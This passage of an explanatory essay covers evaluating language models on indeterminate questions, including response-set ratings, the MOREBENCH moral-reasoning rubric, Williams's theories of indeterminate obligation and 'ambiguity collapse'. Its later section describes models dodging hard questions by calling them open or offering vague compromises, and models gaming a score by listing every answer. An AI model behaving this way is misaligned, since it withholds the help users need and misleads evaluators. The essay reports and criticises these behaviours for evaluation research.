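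Models also differ in how they choose when both answers seem acceptable. When judge models had to say whether a text was fluent and answered no, the chance that they would also have accepted yes ranged from about 10% to 53% across models. A judge can therefore agree with people about which labels are reasonable and still appear inaccurate because it chooses differently among them. On toxicity, Mistral Small ranked seventh of eight judges under forced choice but first with response sets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ranked first under forced choice, did 30% worse than Mistral Small at deciding which comments to filter.

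These figures depend on an assumption about how people break ties. The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers simulated people's response sets using a range of tie-breaking habits they had measured in the models. The largest losses appear only under some of these habits. The proof about lost information doesn't depend on the simulation.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding an option such as "maybe" and telling raters when to use it. If that isn't possible, raters should mark every answer they consider reasonable. If an evaluator already has a large set of forced choices, collecting both kinds of rating for about 100 items recovers most of the benefit. If only forced choices are available, it is best to compare the full spread of labels instead of the majority label.

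The score can then be the squared difference between how often people and the model include each answer, summed over the answers. Suppose 80% of lawyers consider "covered" a defensible answer to the trampoline question and 60% consider "not covered" defensible. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some lawyers accept both. A model that includes the two answers in 90% and 50% of its runs has an error of 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02. A model that gives only "covered" in every run has an error of 0.2² + 0.6², or 0.40.

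For a single question with an agreed set of defensible answers, the evaluator can use a simpler score. It is the number of answers that appear on both the model's list and the key, divided by the number that appear on at least one of them. Suppose there are two possible verdicts. If the key contains both, a model that lists both scores 1 and a model that lists one scores 0.5. If the key contains only one, listing both scores 0.5, while listing one scores 1 or 0. If a model assigns an 80% probability to its preferred verdict being the right one when only one is right, listing both gives it a higher expected score only when it assigns more than a 37.5% probability to both being defensible. The test has to mix open questions with settled ones, or models could learn to list every answer.

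### Scoring the reasoning

Scoring only the verdict can't distinguish a careful argument from a lucky guess, and the score matters less when both verdicts are acceptable. *MOREBENCH* (2025) describes a test that grades the reasoning and ignores the conclusion. Its 1,000 moral scenarios include everyday dilemmas, such as whether to force down an unappealing meal a friend cooked, and decisions an AI agent might have to make alone.

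The researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write at least 20 criteria for each scenario, 23,018 in all. Most criteria describe something that good reasoning should contain, such as a particular person's interests or an explanation of how two considerations trade off. Others describe faults, such as recommending something illegal. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to 3, and a second expert reviewed every list. An AI judge decides which criteria the reasoning meets.

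To check whether the criteria favor one side, the researchers had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 scenarios. The two groups of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the experts in the first group argued for randomly assigned conclusions, so if the criteria favored helping a friend in one scenario and telling the truth in another, the bias would tend to cancel out in the averages. An evaluator using this method on a disputed question should therefore compare strong arguments for both answers to that question.

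On average, the 14 models in the main results satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other. Their scores on the test were almost unrelated to their results in mathematics, programming and general reasoning. So equal performance in science gives an evaluator little reason to treat two models as equals on moral questions, at least for models from 2025. The scores are based mostly on the models' working notes, though, and some developers release only summaries of these, so part of the difference between models may come from how much of their reasoning the researchers could see.

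In the trampoline case, the criteria might require a model to consider the policy's purpose, other uses of the word in the policy, and the rule that favors the customer. A model that does all this should then score equally well whether it concludes "covered" or "not covered".

### Choosing what to do next

An evaluator who is only grading models can accept every defensible answer, but if someone needs a decision, the right action depends on why the question is open.

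*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguous tasks from vague ones, which need different remedies. When a question is ambiguous, the easiest remedy is to ask the person what they meant. In the worked case, the 7% chance of ambiguity may justify asking, since one short question can remove it. Asking doesn't help with vagueness, because the customer asking about the trampoline can't define "landscaping" any more precisely than the models can.

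The evaluator can also refer the question to whoever has authority to settle it, such as a court, the insurer's claims committee or the team that maintains a model specification. If they can be relied on to do so, referral is worthwhile when its expected loss is lower than that of the best verdict available without it. In the worked case, that limit is 0.36 units if excusing an error is three times as bad as wrongly recording one, and 0.88 units if it is ten times as bad.

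When the same kind of dispute keeps coming up, amending the text may be better than referring each case. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation system in which a model judges each post against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the post to the policy's writers, who can clarify the wording. An insurer could similarly add a sentence about trampolines to its policy, which would settle later claims but couldn't fairly be applied to claims already made.

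An amendment can also do harm. If diplomats left a clause open so that states with different interests could all sign, making the clause precise could break up the agreement. Courts sometimes respond to such problems by deciding only the case before them and leaving the general question for later, and an evaluator can do the same.

### Fixing a default when nothing settles the question

Sometimes a person must act when no authority will rule in time and the text can't be changed. They then use a default answer, much as a court applies a closure rule. Philosophers disagree about what justifies such a choice. *Indeterminate Oughts* (Williams 2017) compares three kinds of view, using the example of a promise. You tell Mary at a party that you will support her in an election, then learn that her rival Fred has much better policies. You remember every word, but the words were ambiguous and you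 were moderately drunk, so it is a borderline case of promising.

One view treats an underdetermined question like ordinary uncertainty. If there is no fact about whether you made a promise, you would act as if you had forgotten whether you made it, and weigh the two possibilities by their probabilities. This view needs no new theory of action, but it seems odd to wonder about something when you know there is no fact to discover. It also has trouble with choices like giving to an arts charity or a homeless charity, which an extra penny for one wouldn't settle.

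The best-known defense of this view is a version of the epistemic account of vagueness. It holds that we can't know where a vague word stops applying, because small changes in how people use the word would move that boundary. Williams thinks this fits "permissible" badly. Two communities could apply the word very differently and still be disagreeing about the same thing, so its meaning doesn't seem to shift with usage.

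Another group of views revises classical logic or its theory of truth. On these views, it may be neither true nor false that you should vote for Mary, or both true and false, or true to some degree. Williams argues that the first two views can give advice that anyone can follow only if they permit either vote. But suppose you have promised to bring a bird something blue, and you can bring a blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork. Obviously you should bring the spoon, yet the first two views would then seem to allow the fork. Degrees of truth avoid this problem because you can choose the option that is permissible to the highest degree.

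Williams's own proposal, mind making, is that a choice is permissible unless it is determinately impermissible, but you have to make up your mind about similar cases as well as this vote. If you vote for Mary, you commit yourself to treating similar words as promises in future. Without such a commitment, a series of defensible choices can leave you worse off. For example, you might pay a small fee to move a donation from the arts charity to the homeless charity, and later pay again to move it back. The donation would then be where it began, and you would have lost both fees.

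Mind making still favors the spoon over the fork, because a good agent prefers a reliable way of doing right to an arbitrary judgment. It also explains that such judgments are uncomfortable because you might just as easily have made the opposite one.

The insurer would handle the trampoline differently under each view. If it treats the question as ordinary uncertainty, it compares the expected harm of wrongly paying with that of wrongly refusing. If truth comes in degrees, it pays if calling the trampoline "landscaping" is more true than false. Under mind making, it may pay or refuse, but must then treat later trampolines the same way. Of the three views, mind making gives the strongest support for fixing a default. A chatbot that told one customer "covered" and another with the same policy "not covered" would violate the requirement to treat them the same way, even though each answer is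 defensible.

Mind making also limits what an evaluator may criticize. Williams argues that somebody who stays neutral on an indeterminate question can't fault either choice, because that would mean taking a side. So an evaluator who has called the trampoline question normatively indeterminate can't mark a model down for answering "covered", but can mark it down for answering the next identical case the other way.

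Williams doesn't choose between the three views and leaves open how to combine indeterminacy with ordinary uncertainty. The evaluator in the worked case faces both, since the question is probably underdetermined but there is a 12% chance of an error. Any default should therefore be open to change if somebody later finds a mistake.

Guerdan and colleagues would leave the choice of default to whoever uses the ratings. For example, a children's website might remove every comment that is toxic on at least one reasonable reading, while a forum for political debate might keep such comments. The evaluator can report both readings and let each site decide.

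### Letting a model settle the question silently

If nobody openly sets a default, the model applies one anyway. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this ambiguity collapse. The model settles on one of a term's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the ways in which people would normally discuss and justify the choice. After a state law banned library books that depict "sex acts", an Iowa school district used ChatGPT in 2023 to find them. The Bible is a borderline case, but a yes or no from the model would hide that.

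People resolve ambiguities all the time, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models are different because one system can apply the same interpretation to a huge number of cases, and because users tend to treat its confident prose as final. A chatbot's answer also usually lacks the identifiable author, stated reasons and route of appeal that a court's interpretation has. An employer who asks a model for the "most qualified" applicant may never learn that it weighted productivity above teamwork, and may mistake that value judgment for a fact.

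The effects can accumulate. If a team uses a model to label posts as toxic, the model's reading of "toxic" becomes part of the dataset, and later researchers may treat it as the truth. Agreement between models could make the problem worse, because users would see no sign that another reading exists.

The argument is mostly conceptual, and its examples illustrate the risks without measuring how often they cause harm. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to pick one interpretation to be useful at all. Users would find it intolerable to choose between readings of every vague word. It makes more sense for the model to state its assumption when another reasonable reading would change the decision. For instance, it could tell the customer that the trampoline is covered only if "landscaping" includes installing equipment. An interface could also let users switch between the model's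 best guess and a list of alternatives.

### When "underdetermined" becomes an excuse

A model can avoid wrong answers by calling every hard question open. Evaluators are tempted to do the same because it saves them the work of finding the mistake, and developers are tempted because an underdetermined question doesn't count against their model.

*MOREBENCH* reports that Claude Opus 4.1's reasoning satisfied only 32% of the criteria about helping the user toward a decision, compared with 68% for GPT-5. When the researchers read the working notes of Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, they found that both often gave a detached analysis and recommended a "nuanced compromise" without concrete steps. The final answers may have been more specific, so this doesn't show that users received worse advice. But balance can take the place of reasoning, so an evaluator shouldn't reward a model just for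 mentioning both sides.

A model that labels a question underdetermined should have to give at least two defensible answers with the best reason for each, list which answers are ruled out, and identify what would settle the question. Otherwise, the label shows only that the model couldn't find the answer. In the trampoline case, the model might answer that "landscaping" can mean altering the grounds or tending plants and soil, that the policy doesn't specify which, and that a definition elsewhere in the policy would settle the question.

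The evaluator's own verdicts also need checking. If the probabilities in the worked case are right, about 12 of every 100 such verdicts of "underdetermined" will be wrong because the disagreement came from an error. The evaluator can keep the transcripts and have a stronger model or a specialist re-examine a sample of them later. If the review finds errors in 30 of 100, the checks were weaker or overlapped more than the evaluator assumed, and the other verdicts that relied on those checks need to be re-examined.
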